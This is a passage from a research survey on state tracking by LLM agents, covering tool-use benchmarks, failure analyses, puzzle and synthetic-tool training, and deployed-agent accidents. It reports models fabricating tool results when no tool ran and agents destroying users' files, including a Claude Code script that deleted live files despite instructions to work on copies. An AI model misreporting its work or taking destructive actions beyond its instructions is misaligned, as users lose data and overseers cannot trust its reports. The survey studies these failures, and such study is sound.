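The best-known benchmarks of this kind are the τ-bench family, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes bookings or orders. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page showed GPT-5.1 leading on the airline tasks with 80.0%. *tau2 bench airline*, apparently an undated copy of the same table, lists Claude Fable 5 at 79.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2%, Claude Opus 5 at 78.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 78.7%. Ling 3.1 Flash reached 79.3% and costs 3 cents per task, compared with 92 cents for Claude Fable 5.

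The reported standard deviations are between 1.3 and 2.6 points, so these differences mean little. Such different models all score close to 80%, so the airline tasks probably no longer distinguish between them. Failures on the remaining fifth could come from a weakness that all the models share, or from unclear policies and mistakes by the simulated customer. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, uses the benchmark to compare providers rather than the models' abilities. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for the original version, has stopped adding new models. It also dropped one agent design whose built-in examples included test tasks.

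METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by how long tasks take a skilled person. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, summarises METR's 2025 estimates. The leading models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than four hours. The task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would be eight times its 2025 length by late 2026.

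This is strong evidence of overall progress, but it does not show how much state tracking has improved. METR measures tasks by human working time, whereas horizon length counts the steps a model completes. An hour of work may involve two changes to a file or two hundred, and the agent may be able to reread the file after each one. Models could therefore manage longer tasks because they plan better, know more about software or check their work more often, without getting better at tracking state.

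### What share of failures comes from a wrong belief

Several studies sort failed runs into categories to look for the causes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for business workflows, *OptionWorld* (2026) for long-term personal assistants, and *STAGE-Claw* (2026) for agents that update calendars, notes and email. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures from websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analyses about 10,000 runs by seven models.

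| Study | Closest category to a wrong believed state | Share of failures | Why the share is not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | wrong state update | 10.3% | includes misunderstood requests and leaves out ignored errors |
| *OptionWorld* | state or updating errors | 6.4% | may describe only one model, Grok |
| *STAGE-Claw* | missing, incomplete or misdirected changes | 95.4% | describes the result, whatever the cause |
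| Wang, Bai and colleagues | spread over several categories | cannot be separated | one run can belong to several categories |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | state tracking, one of several skills | no figure in the abstract | failure types and skills are different classifications |

The range from 6% to 95% comes mostly from differences in definitions. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 79.9% of failures fall under "tool usage", where the agent doesn't recover from an error or a failed search, and sometimes continues as if its action had worked. An agent that overlooks the failed move of january.txt would fall into this category rather than wrong state updates. The true share of failures that involve wrong beliefs could therefore be well above 10%. It could also be below 10%, because an agent may update the wrong record after misreading the request.

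Wang, Bai and colleagues also report failure categories that don't isolate wrong beliefs about state. They made tasks longer in stages, collected over 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude models, and had a language model label the failures. On a sample of 40 failed runs, the labels agreed well with one human annotator's. If a command fails with "permission denied" and the agent carries on, that counts as an environment failure. If a command fails silently and misleads every later step, that counts as an accumulated error. A wrong guess about who owns a file counts as a false assumption. All three leave the agent with a wrong belief about the state, but the paper puts the first two under failures that arise during a run (72.5% of the total) and the third under limitations of the agent's design (27.5%).

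The paper concludes that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, because poor planning and forgotten instructions are the main problems on longer tasks. That may be right, but its main comparison, between GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, provides little evidence about the effect of making one model larger.

### Ignored results and skipped calls

Simpler tests can isolate one kind of mistake. In *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), 750 of the 1,000 questions require a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember. For example, it may return a stock price that differs from any the model has seen. A model has skipped the tool if it never made a valid call, and has ignored the result if it made a valid call but left the returned value out of its answer.

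Depending on the model, 0.7% to 30.4% of answers ignored the tool's result, and 11.8% to 28.5% skipped the tool. Ignored results made up 3% of failures for Qwen3.5-27B and 58% for Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest and highest shares among the 19 models tested. The test includes several sizes of model from the same family.

| Family and sizes, in billions of parameters | Ignored the result | Skipped the tool |
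|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: 8, 70 | 30.4%, 11.2% | 20.6%, 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5: 7, 32, 72 | 5.1%, 4.4%, 2.0% | 28.5%, 12.1%, 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5: 9, 27 | 2.8%, 0.7% | 26.5%, 21.6% |

Within each family, larger models ignored fewer tool results, but they did not always skip fewer tool calls. The largest Llama skipped more calls than the small one, and the largest Qwen2.5 skipped more than the middle one. Training also mattered a great deal, since Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters ignored results less than half as often as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

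QwQ-32B, a reasoning model the same size as the middle Qwen2.5 model, ignored slightly fewer results than that model (3.1% against 4.4%, a difference that could be due to chance) but skipped more calls (16.0% against 12.1%). The test limited every model to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of QwQ's reasoning short. Each question stands alone and nothing changes between calls, so ToolFailBench measures whether a model uses what it has just read, not whether it can follow a series of changes.

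A model can report a result even when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found such fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Most of it occurred because the model wrote the tool call and its final answer in the same message, and the test software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could execute. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with the standard interface for tool calls. Fabrication didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, with rates of 6.5%, 0% and 17% for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These rates don't measure how often poor state tracking causes failures, because the model had no tool result to track.

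Another experiment by Gurram comes closer to testing beliefs. After the agent wrote its first tool call, the software secretly changed one value in it, so a request about London might fetch data about Manchester. The agent could discover the change only from the reply. When the altered call ran without an error, wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. In the full set of paired runs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The error rate of the reasoning model o3-mini also rose, from 23% to 57%, although it had only 35 pairs. The models are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may notice such changes more often.

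The same study shows why it matters to check the state. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when the grader looked for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when a program checked the calls, their values and the resulting state.

### When the information itself is unreliable

An agent's observations may also be wrong or incomplete. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents under these conditions in a grid game where the agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only the area around it, and up to a fifth of the cells may be misreported. Hazards spread, and the game moves the agent to another place every 50 steps. Later in the game, the agent's movements become less reliable. It can use energy to see further or reveal hidden cells.

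GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Some of their beliefs must have been wrong however well they tracked the state, because the observations were false or the change was out of view. The researchers didn't record beliefs, so we don't know what share of the losses was due to poor tracking.

Smaller models sometimes won more often than their larger counterparts. GPT-5 mini won 30% of games on the largest grid, compared with 26% for GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash won 42% on the middle grid, compared with 28% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 50 games per score, either difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini used more of its early moves to look around, and its wins took the fewest steps on every grid. Qwen3-235B, which ran without reasoning, won one game out of 150 and spent much of its energy trying things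 out before it had looked around. This is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, but Qwen3 differs from the other models in too many ways to be a fair control.

### Reasoning that replaces looking

Reasoning sharply reduced violations in the file-lock study, mostly because the agent acted on facts already in its history. Reasoning has had mixed results on tool-use benchmarks, which often require the agent to get new facts.

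*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined 4,018 runs in which agents tried to fix software problems. It defines overthinking as relying on an internal simulation of what would happen instead of getting the answer from the environment. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high on overthinking as other models, and runs with higher scores were less likely to succeed. Hard problems could cause both overthinking and failure, so this correlation doesn't prove that overthinking causes failure. The researchers also let a model try each problem twice at low reasoning effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This nearly matched the success rate at high effort, at 43% lower computing cost, so the score seems to help identify bad attempts.

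Reasoning may also lead a model to call tools that it doesn't have. This is a simple kind of false belief, since the prompt lists the available tools and that list hasn't changed. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that invented tool calls became more common after reinforcement learning for reasoning, after training on a stronger model's reasoning, and with a model's reasoning mode switched on. Training on mathematics alone had the same effect. Further comparisons linked the increase to reasoning itself more than to reinforcement learning in general. Task performance improved as invented calls became more common.

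Nobody appears to have repeated either study on the current leading models, but a related experiment, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026), points to the same conclusion. It inserted faults into tools over 1,920 trials with six models. Agents reacted as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time after an error message, and 58.8% of the time after a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so 58.8% overstates how often they detected one. Reasoning versions noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, and although they changed their plans more often, they recovered no better.

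According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the Princeton group behind the τ-bench leaderboard also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its agent runs. That result covers many tasks and agent designs and doesn't show why accuracy fell.

These findings are consistent with the experiments in which reasoning lengthened the sequences a model could follow. In a running sum, the prompt contains every number, so more reasoning can help only by making better use of that information. When a tool has returned a wrong value without an error, more reasoning about that value may just produce a better argument for it. Reasoning can still help if it leads the agent to ask for a second source, which these models did too rarely.

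### From computing the state to knowing when to check it

Only the agent changes the data in E-Bench, so it could read the relevant rows before every change and would need to track very little. Agents that made more tool calls tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.57 across models and products and 0.89 on the music service. Zheng and colleagues interpret a low number of calls to mean that the agent acted too soon. But stronger models may simply be more persistent, so extra calls alone might not help a weaker one.

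Agents without exact tools had short horizons on the software, web and database subsets in *The Deterministic Horizon*. When agents have tools, their success depends more on when they use them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied this decision with a benchmark called When2Tool. Its tasks come in easy versions, which models can mostly do without tools, and hard versions, which they mostly can't. In one group of tasks, the model has to follow a procedure, such as a program that repeats a calculation 20 times, and can either trace it in text or run it.

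By default, models called tools too readily. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also made them skip calls they needed, and having them first reason about whether they needed a tool helped only partly. With both instructions, Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Having Llama 3.1 8B reason first lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the calls it was going to make but never issued a valid one.

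Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before it began to write. The classifier predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, scoring 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers used this prediction to start each reply with a sentence stating whether the model needed a tool. This removed 38% of the tool calls and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. The models' internal activity evidently contained a usable signal of their limits that their written reasoning didn't fully reflect. Across the six models, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the signal was weakest in the smallest, but size made little difference beyond 4 billion parameters.

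When2Tool shows that a model can recognise when a calculation is too hard for it. It doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a fact may be out of date, because nothing in its tasks changes after the model has read it. A model can see from the question that multiplying two large numbers will be hard, but an agent can't tell from its history whether another user has just deleted a file.

Where the history does record changes, deciding when to check should be easier than computing the new state. If a file's lock flips several times, the agent has to count the flips to know whether the file is locked, but it only has to notice that a flip has happened since its last check to know that it should look again. The second task belongs to an easier one of the four levels of state tracking, because each event sets a flag to "out of date" and each check sets it back to "current", instead of each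 event flipping the flag. In the file-lock study, Qwen3.5-9B checked the lock about half the time when a flip had made its note false.

The agent still has to connect the event with the right fact. If files swap names, it may check the wrong file and find nothing unusual. It can also be less likely to check when it has an old summary. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 worked in environments whose tools changed between versions. When it received a summary of its experience with earlier versions, a larger share of its failures came from not finding tools that were now available. It could consult the current list of tools, but it seemed to rely on the summary.

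An agent gets no signal when something changes unannounced, so it needs a rule that doesn't depend on suspicion, such as rereading a record before making any change it can't undo. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, prompting agents to check after every call didn't close the gap between reported errors and silent ones. If a tool returns a plausible wrong value, the agent has to compare it with a different source, and an instruction to check doesn't specify which source to trust.

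## Whether training on puzzles and simulations carries over to tool use

Prompts alone don't make agents check reliably, so developers also try to train models to track state better and form better habits. Realistic tool environments are expensive to build, whereas a program can generate and grade endless puzzles. Some developers therefore train on puzzles and hope the benefit carries over to tool use. Training on longer sequences helped models follow more changes of the same kind, while imitating solved swap puzzles added only 0.9 points on deep ones. Both experiments trained and tested on the same task, so they don't show whether the benefit carries over to other tasks.

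### What would count as transfer

State tracking transfers if a model trained on one kind of state change, such as boxes pushed around a grid, gets better at following another kind, such as edits to a database made through tools it has never used. A fair test compares this model with a copy that received the same amount of training on other data. Comparing it with the model before this training could overstate transfer, because almost any reinforcement learning can teach a model to put its answer in the right place, stay within a token limit or keep going until the task is finished.

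Researchers often use "generalisation" for something weaker than transfer from puzzles and simulations to tool use. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar setting, such as moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, from tasks with different tools, states and goals. It points out that much of the published evidence concerns new tasks in familiar settings.

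Correlations between puzzle scores and agent scores are weaker evidence still. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared how eight models ranked on five games and on 20 other benchmarks. Ranks on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with ranks in mathematics and coding. But models with more parameters or better training tend to do better at everything, so scores on two skills can correlate even if training on one doesn't improve the other. The sample of eight models is also very small, and five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, of which about five would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if none were related. When the researchers trained a model on Sokoban, its scores on school mathematics and database queries did not improve.

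### Sokoban, blocks and a web shop

That experiment used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban with a single box on a 6-by-6 board, and another on a tiny version of Tetris with two shapes. The model could send up to five moves before it saw the board again, so the training required a little state tracking.

| Test | Untrained | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
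| Sokoban, 6-by-6 board | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| Sokoban, 8-by-8 board | 5.9% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Tetris, one shape | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Tetris, two shapes | 4.7% | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Stacking blocks, described in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a list | 17.9% | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a table | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| School mathematics | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
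| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |

The three block-stacking tests present the same puzzle as a list, a table and sentences. Sokoban training helped a lot with the list and the table but not with the sentences, although the model failed more than a third of those before that training, which left room for improvement. Tracking the blocks is equally hard in all three formats, so the training probably improved how the model reads compact layouts more than how it tracks what has moved.

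WebShop is the only test here that resembles tool use, and the 12-point gain on it from Sokoban training falls by about half when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. In the main experiment, the model had to write its reasoning between special markers before each action. Sokoban training raised its score in that format from 7.0% to 19.1%, but the untrained model scored 37.9% when it wrote only the actions. A copy trained and tested without written reasoning scored 43.8%, a gain of 5.9 points that could be chance with 256 test tasks.

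*lmgame-Bench* also includes a copy of the model trained only on school mathematics, which is close to an equal-training control. The copy improved at mathematics but hardly at all on Sokoban, Tetris or the blocks, so reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain the gains on those puzzles. The control did not cover WebShop.

### Games that raise mathematics scores

Other experiments found larger gains, but on reasoning tests rather than tool use. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. For comparison, they also trained models to imitate 25,000 expert games. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

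| Model | Before | After imitating experts | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, with no training beyond text prediction. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Another result in the paper suggests why. In a dice game that none of the models had practised, the base model won 0.2% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three games, it won about 98%, and so did an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no game training. Skill at negotiation can't plausibly explain a 98-point gain at dice, so the base model had probably been losing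 because it didn't produce legal moves.

Learning the format may not explain all of the gain in mathematics. Training against fixed opponents used the same games and format as self-play but helped less. The researchers also found that the models' solutions to mathematics problems showed habits from the games, such as working through cases one by one.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide more than 100 generators of puzzles with checkable answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on one category of puzzle at a time and tested them on others. Many categories have results from two kinds of training, so readers can see how much the content of the training mattered.

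| Tested on | Untrained | Change after one kind of training | Change after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 24% | +29.1 (algorithms) | +21.8 (games) |
| Arithmetic | 30% | +16.6 (algebra) | +15.6 (algorithms) |
| Cognition | 12% | +13.3 (logic) | +13.1 (games) |
| Geometry | 1% | +22.3 (algorithms) | +6.0 (games) |
| Graphs | 20% | +9.1 (logic) | +2.7 (games) |
| Algorithms | 13% | +7.2 (algebra) | +2.9 (logic) |
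| Games | 8% | +0.8 (algebra) | −0.8 (logic) |
| ARC grid puzzles | 6% | −2.3 (algebra) | −2.2 (games) |

In the first three rows, the model made most of its gain whichever category it had practised. Game training raised its score on a game it hadn't practised from zero to only 3.3%, but raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. These shared gains seem to come from something common to all the training, such as stating the answer properly or reasoning for longer. Geometry is the clearest exception, since practice on algorithms helped far more than practice on games. On outside tests, training on mathematical puzzles added 9.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama on competition problems, but only 0.5 for each on school mathematics. Neither *REASONING GYM* nor *SPIRAL* tested tool use.

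### Training environments that help or harm

Training in one environment can also damage performance in others. In early experiments, Liu, Guan and colleagues found that success in unfamiliar environments fell during training, so part of what they call generalisation is a smaller drop in performance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 150 steps in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, with three repetitions. This is close to the equal-training comparison, because each environment serves as a control for the others.

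Training on Sokoban carried over well. It prepared the model for SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, better than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld did, although the laboratory tasks look much more like household tasks. The researchers attribute this to how much information each observation contains and how much planning the task needs. Four environments are too few to establish that from a correlation, but the researchers also tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations during training. This consistently improved results in other environments. Having the model write out its reasoning during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments, even when it didn't improve performance on the training task.

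Practice with cluttered observations could help an agent that overlooks error messages in its input. It is less likely to help an agent combine many changes, because picking out a relevant fact is a different skill from updating one.

Studies disagree about which training environments help elsewhere. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on ALFWorld consistently helped in other environments, but in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ALFWorld was the weakest of the four. Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25, so Sokoban's success in one study doesn't make other grid puzzles a safe choice.

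A wider mix of training environments seems to help. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on recordings of human play, then used reinforcement learning in up to 16 small synthetic games. The 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 18% of a set of Minecraft tasks before reinforcement learning, 39% after practising two games and 52% after practising all 16, with a total of 25,600 practice episodes in both cases. Unlike most of the others, this comparison controls for the amount of training.

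Control of the keyboard and mouse was the main skill that carried over. On the full set of Minecraft tasks, success in combat rose from 12.5% to 52.3%, while success in harvesting rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. Five of the 16 practice games were about combat. The share of turns in which the agent combined two or more keyboard or mouse inputs rose from 65% to 93%. On a collection of 34 other games, success rose only from 13.1% to 15.9%, which could be chance. The agent received a new screenshot at every step and only a few turns of history, so it had little need to work out the state from past events.

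### Rewards that use the state

A reward for winning doesn't identify which move lost the game. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the actual state to supply this information while training Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a jam.

Suppose the model attempts one Sokoban board eight times and solves it twice. A common method gives each attempt the score

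(result − average result) / standard deviation

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every move in a winning attempt gets +1.73 and every move in a losing one gets −0.58. A losing attempt may contain ten good moves followed by one that pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, but all eleven receive the same penalty.

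*CAST* adds a score for each move. A puzzle-solving program calculates N(s), the smallest number of moves needed to win from state s, and the score is the fall in that number:

N(state before) − N(state after)

If the board is 12 moves from a solution, a good move scores 12 − 11 = 1 and a move in the wrong direction scores 12 − 13 = −1. A move that makes the board unsolvable scores −12. To keep these rare, large penalties from dominating, the method compresses large values, so that 12 becomes 3.18 while 1 becomes 0.88, then rescales all the scores in a batch to a standard size. Finally, it multiplies the result by a constant and adds it to the score for the whole attempt, so the ten good moves score higher than the one that lost the game.

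With the same reward for winning, training with this extra signal beat the methods that lacked it on all three games. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the gains also carried over to ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. But in *CAST* only the solver needs the exact state. The model sees the current board at every turn, and the reward doesn't measure how accurately it represents the board, so the gains could come entirely from choosing better moves.

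A state-prediction objective is meant to train the model's belief about the environment's state directly. The model receives the history and a proposed action and predicts what the environment will return. The environment then carries out the action, and training rewards predictions that match the result. This provides a training signal after every action, including those in failed attempts, and requires no solver. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares training on the effects of actions with training on success alone, in ALFWorld and the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. It trains and tests within each benchmark, so it tests whether such training helps in a familiar environment but not whether the gains transfer to a new one.

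Predicting replies is also easier than predicting states. In the example with january.txt, an agent that missed the failed move would still predict every later reply correctly. A prediction objective therefore has to include the state of the files, or the reward won't penalize errors like this one.

*StateForge* (2026) records the changes a correct run makes in a synthetic environment. It keeps only training examples that reproduce those changes exactly, and gives partial credit for partial matches during reinforcement learning. Some examples show an agent recovering from a mistake. Models of two sizes improved on tool-use benchmarks, but they were compared with the same models before this training, so other effects of training may account for some of the improvement.

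*StateAlign* (2026) has the better control because it compares two rewards on the same data, so any gain must come from the reward. It turns records of tool use into pairs of situations that need different actions because they differ in what the agent knows, what its tools can do or how far the task has progressed. One pair might contain the same folder after a successful move and after a failed one. The model writes its reasoning and action for one situation. The reward compares this text, token by token, under both situations and is higher when the text fits the agent's actual situation. At three sizes of Qwen3, this led to less tool hallucination (roughly, inventing tools or results) than rewarding success alone. The result suggests that training can make a model's actions depend more on the current state, which is useful even if the model is no better at following a long series of changes.

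### Synthetic tools

Training on invented tools is closer to real tool use than training on puzzles. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, which generates tools from descriptions of their inputs and outputs, such as a tool that takes a film title and returns an actor's name. It then chains two to eight of these tools into a task. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 12,000 tasks, then tested the models on 75 new tools from the same generator and on two outside benchmarks, ToolQA and NESTFUL.

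| Test | Llama: before | Llama: reinforcement learning | Llama: imitation | Qwen: before | Qwen: reinforcement learning | Qwen: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New RandomWorld tools | 48.3% | 72.1% | 85.5% | 10.9% | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| ToolQA, easy | 23.6% | 25.1% | 8.6% | 25.8% | 24.3% | 30.7% |
| ToolQA, hard | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| NESTFUL, correct result | 16% | 10% | 4% | 28% | 30% | 32% |

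The models trained on RandomWorld learned to use unfamiliar tools from the same generator, but little of this carried over to NESTFUL, where Llama got worse and Qwen improved slightly. Reinforcement learning on a quarter of the tasks gave Qwen almost the same NESTFUL score as the full set, which would make sense if it had mainly learned conventions for writing calls. Hammer, another Qwen2.5 7B model, which its developers had tuned for tool use, scored 34% on NESTFUL, higher than any model trained on RandomWorld. It scored 1.1% on the RandomWorld tools, probably because the format was unfamiliar.

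RandomWorld requires little state tracking. A generated tool returns a random value of the right type, and returns the same value if the agent repeats the call. The agent has to pass results from one call to the next, but its calls rarely change anything it has to remember.

In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) present COVERT-RL, a method that adds useless tools, vague requests, cluttered replies and errors to simple tasks. When a tool reports a connection error, for example, the agent earns its reward by acknowledging the failure instead of inventing an answer. The researchers compared COVERT-RL with training agents to imitate TOUCAN, a set of 1.5 million records of tool use, on the benchmarks BFCL and ACEBench.

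| Test category | 7B: before | 7B: COVERT-RL | 7B: TOUCAN | 14B: before | 14B: COVERT-RL | 14B: TOUCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that no tool fits (BFCL) | 67.9% | 80.1% | 75.1% | 69.3% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Basic calls (ACEBench) | 60.0% | 73.3% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Unusual or faulty cases (ACEBench) | 36.5% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 68.6% | 70.4% | 27.3% |
| Tasks over several turns (BFCL) | 10.0% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 18.3% |
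| Agent tasks (ACEBench) | 10.2% | 9.2% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 24.0% |

COVERT-RL improved the skills it trained, including, in the smaller model, the response to faulty tools. It did not improve scores in the two categories with long interactions, which are the most likely to need state tracking. Xu and colleagues expected this, because their simulated tools return prepared answers and don't model how one action affects later ones. Imitating the TOUCAN records improved scores in both categories, so training can raise them at this model size. The difference may be due to the content of the records, their number or the training method, since TOUCAN has far more data and uses no reinforcement learning.

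*Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks in which tool calls change the state of a simulated server. The reward was 1 if the final state was correct and 0 otherwise. Scores rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, while mathematics and coding scores held steady or rose modestly. These are the most relevant gains from synthetic tools, but they are measured against the model's own previous version, so they don't show how much the changing state contributed. Testing that would require a comparison with equal further training on tools without a changing state.

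### Separating better tracking from other gains

Of the possible explanations, better output formatting has the most direct support. It accounts for most of the WebShop gain from Sokoban and probably for much of what base models gained from games. Xu and colleagues used the same plain prompt in training and testing, and argue that their gains therefore reflect ability and not adaptation to a format. But their model had practised with that prompt and the others hadn't, so the gains could instead reflect adaptation to it. They attribute the 14-billion-parameter TOUCAN model's drop from 68.6% to 27.3% on unusual cases to the prompt. A fairer test would use several prompts that none of the models had practised with.

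Longer reasoning can't explain the large gains in the test on new RandomWorld tools, because every model could write at most 128 tokens per turn. But reasoning probably mattered in *SPIRAL*. One version of the training caused the model to stop writing its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the stable version, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

Researchers can test whether an agent has learned to check more often by counting its lookups, or by comparing its results when it can look and when it can't. Sokoban gives an agent no practice at deciding when to look, because the player always sees the board.

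The clearest test of whether training improves tracking is to compare an agent's success before and after training, both with and without a state oracle, a program that supplies the current state. Suppose that success without the oracle rises from 30% to 45%. If success with the oracle also rises, from 60% to 75%, the gain probably comes from planning, format or some other skill. If success with the oracle stays at 60%, better tracking is the likelier cause. Nobody appears to have run this comparison for puzzle training. The file system with hidden lock values would suit it well, provided that the agent reasons before each command, because the small models tested there made poor use of a correct table when they acted without reasoning.

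## Evidence from deployed agents

The folders and databases in the training experiments are synthetic, so nobody loses anything when an agent damages them. Deployed agents work on people's own computers, where a folder may be a link to another folder and a mistake can destroy a year's work. Users' reports of such accidents show that a given kind of failure still happens with recent models and real data. They can't show how often it happens, because people rarely publish the sessions that went well. They also can't show whether more reasoning would have prevented an accident, since nobody reruns the same session with only the reasoning changed.

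Developers sometimes blame an agent for damage that another program caused. One complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept resetting a project folder and destroying unsaved changes. The developer later found that the cause was a tool they had built and left running. Reports that list the commands in order are therefore much stronger evidence than reports that describe only the damage.

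### A folder that was never created

The best-known early case closely resembles the failed move of january.txt. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which relies on Gupta's report, the agent tried and failed to create a folder, then carried on as if it existed. When the agent moved the files, it overwrote all but one of them.

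A move command can do this because it may treat the destination folder's name as a new name for the file if the folder doesn't exist. The table shows a simplified version of the case with three files, A, B and C.

| Command | Actual state | Believed state |
|---|---|---|
| Create a folder named new | A, B and C; no folder | A, B and C; new is empty |
| Move A into new | B and C; a file named new with A's contents | B and C; A is in new |
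| Move B into new | C; a file named new with B's contents | C; A and B are in new |
| Move C into new | a file named new with C's contents | A, B and C are in new |

The computer carries out each move successfully, so its replies fit the agent's false belief and give the agent no reason to stop.

It is less clear why the agent missed the first failure. In the session that Gupta published (as anuraag2601) in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, Gemini wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. Gemini was guessing after the damage, and a model's account of its own mistake may be wrong. If the command failed silently, the agent never observed the failure, but if it returned an error, the agent had that information in its context and didn't use it. Either way, listing the parent folder before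 the first move would have shown that the new folder was missing.

### A test copy that led back to the originals

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the post has since disappeared. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the coverage on several news sites all traces back to that post.

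The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. It completed the first ten of eleven tasks without trouble. The last task was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other locations on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files in those locations.

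| Moment | Actual state | Believed state that would explain the action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the script | the mirror holds 7,332 files of its own and 614 junctions to the live project | the mirror is a separate copy |
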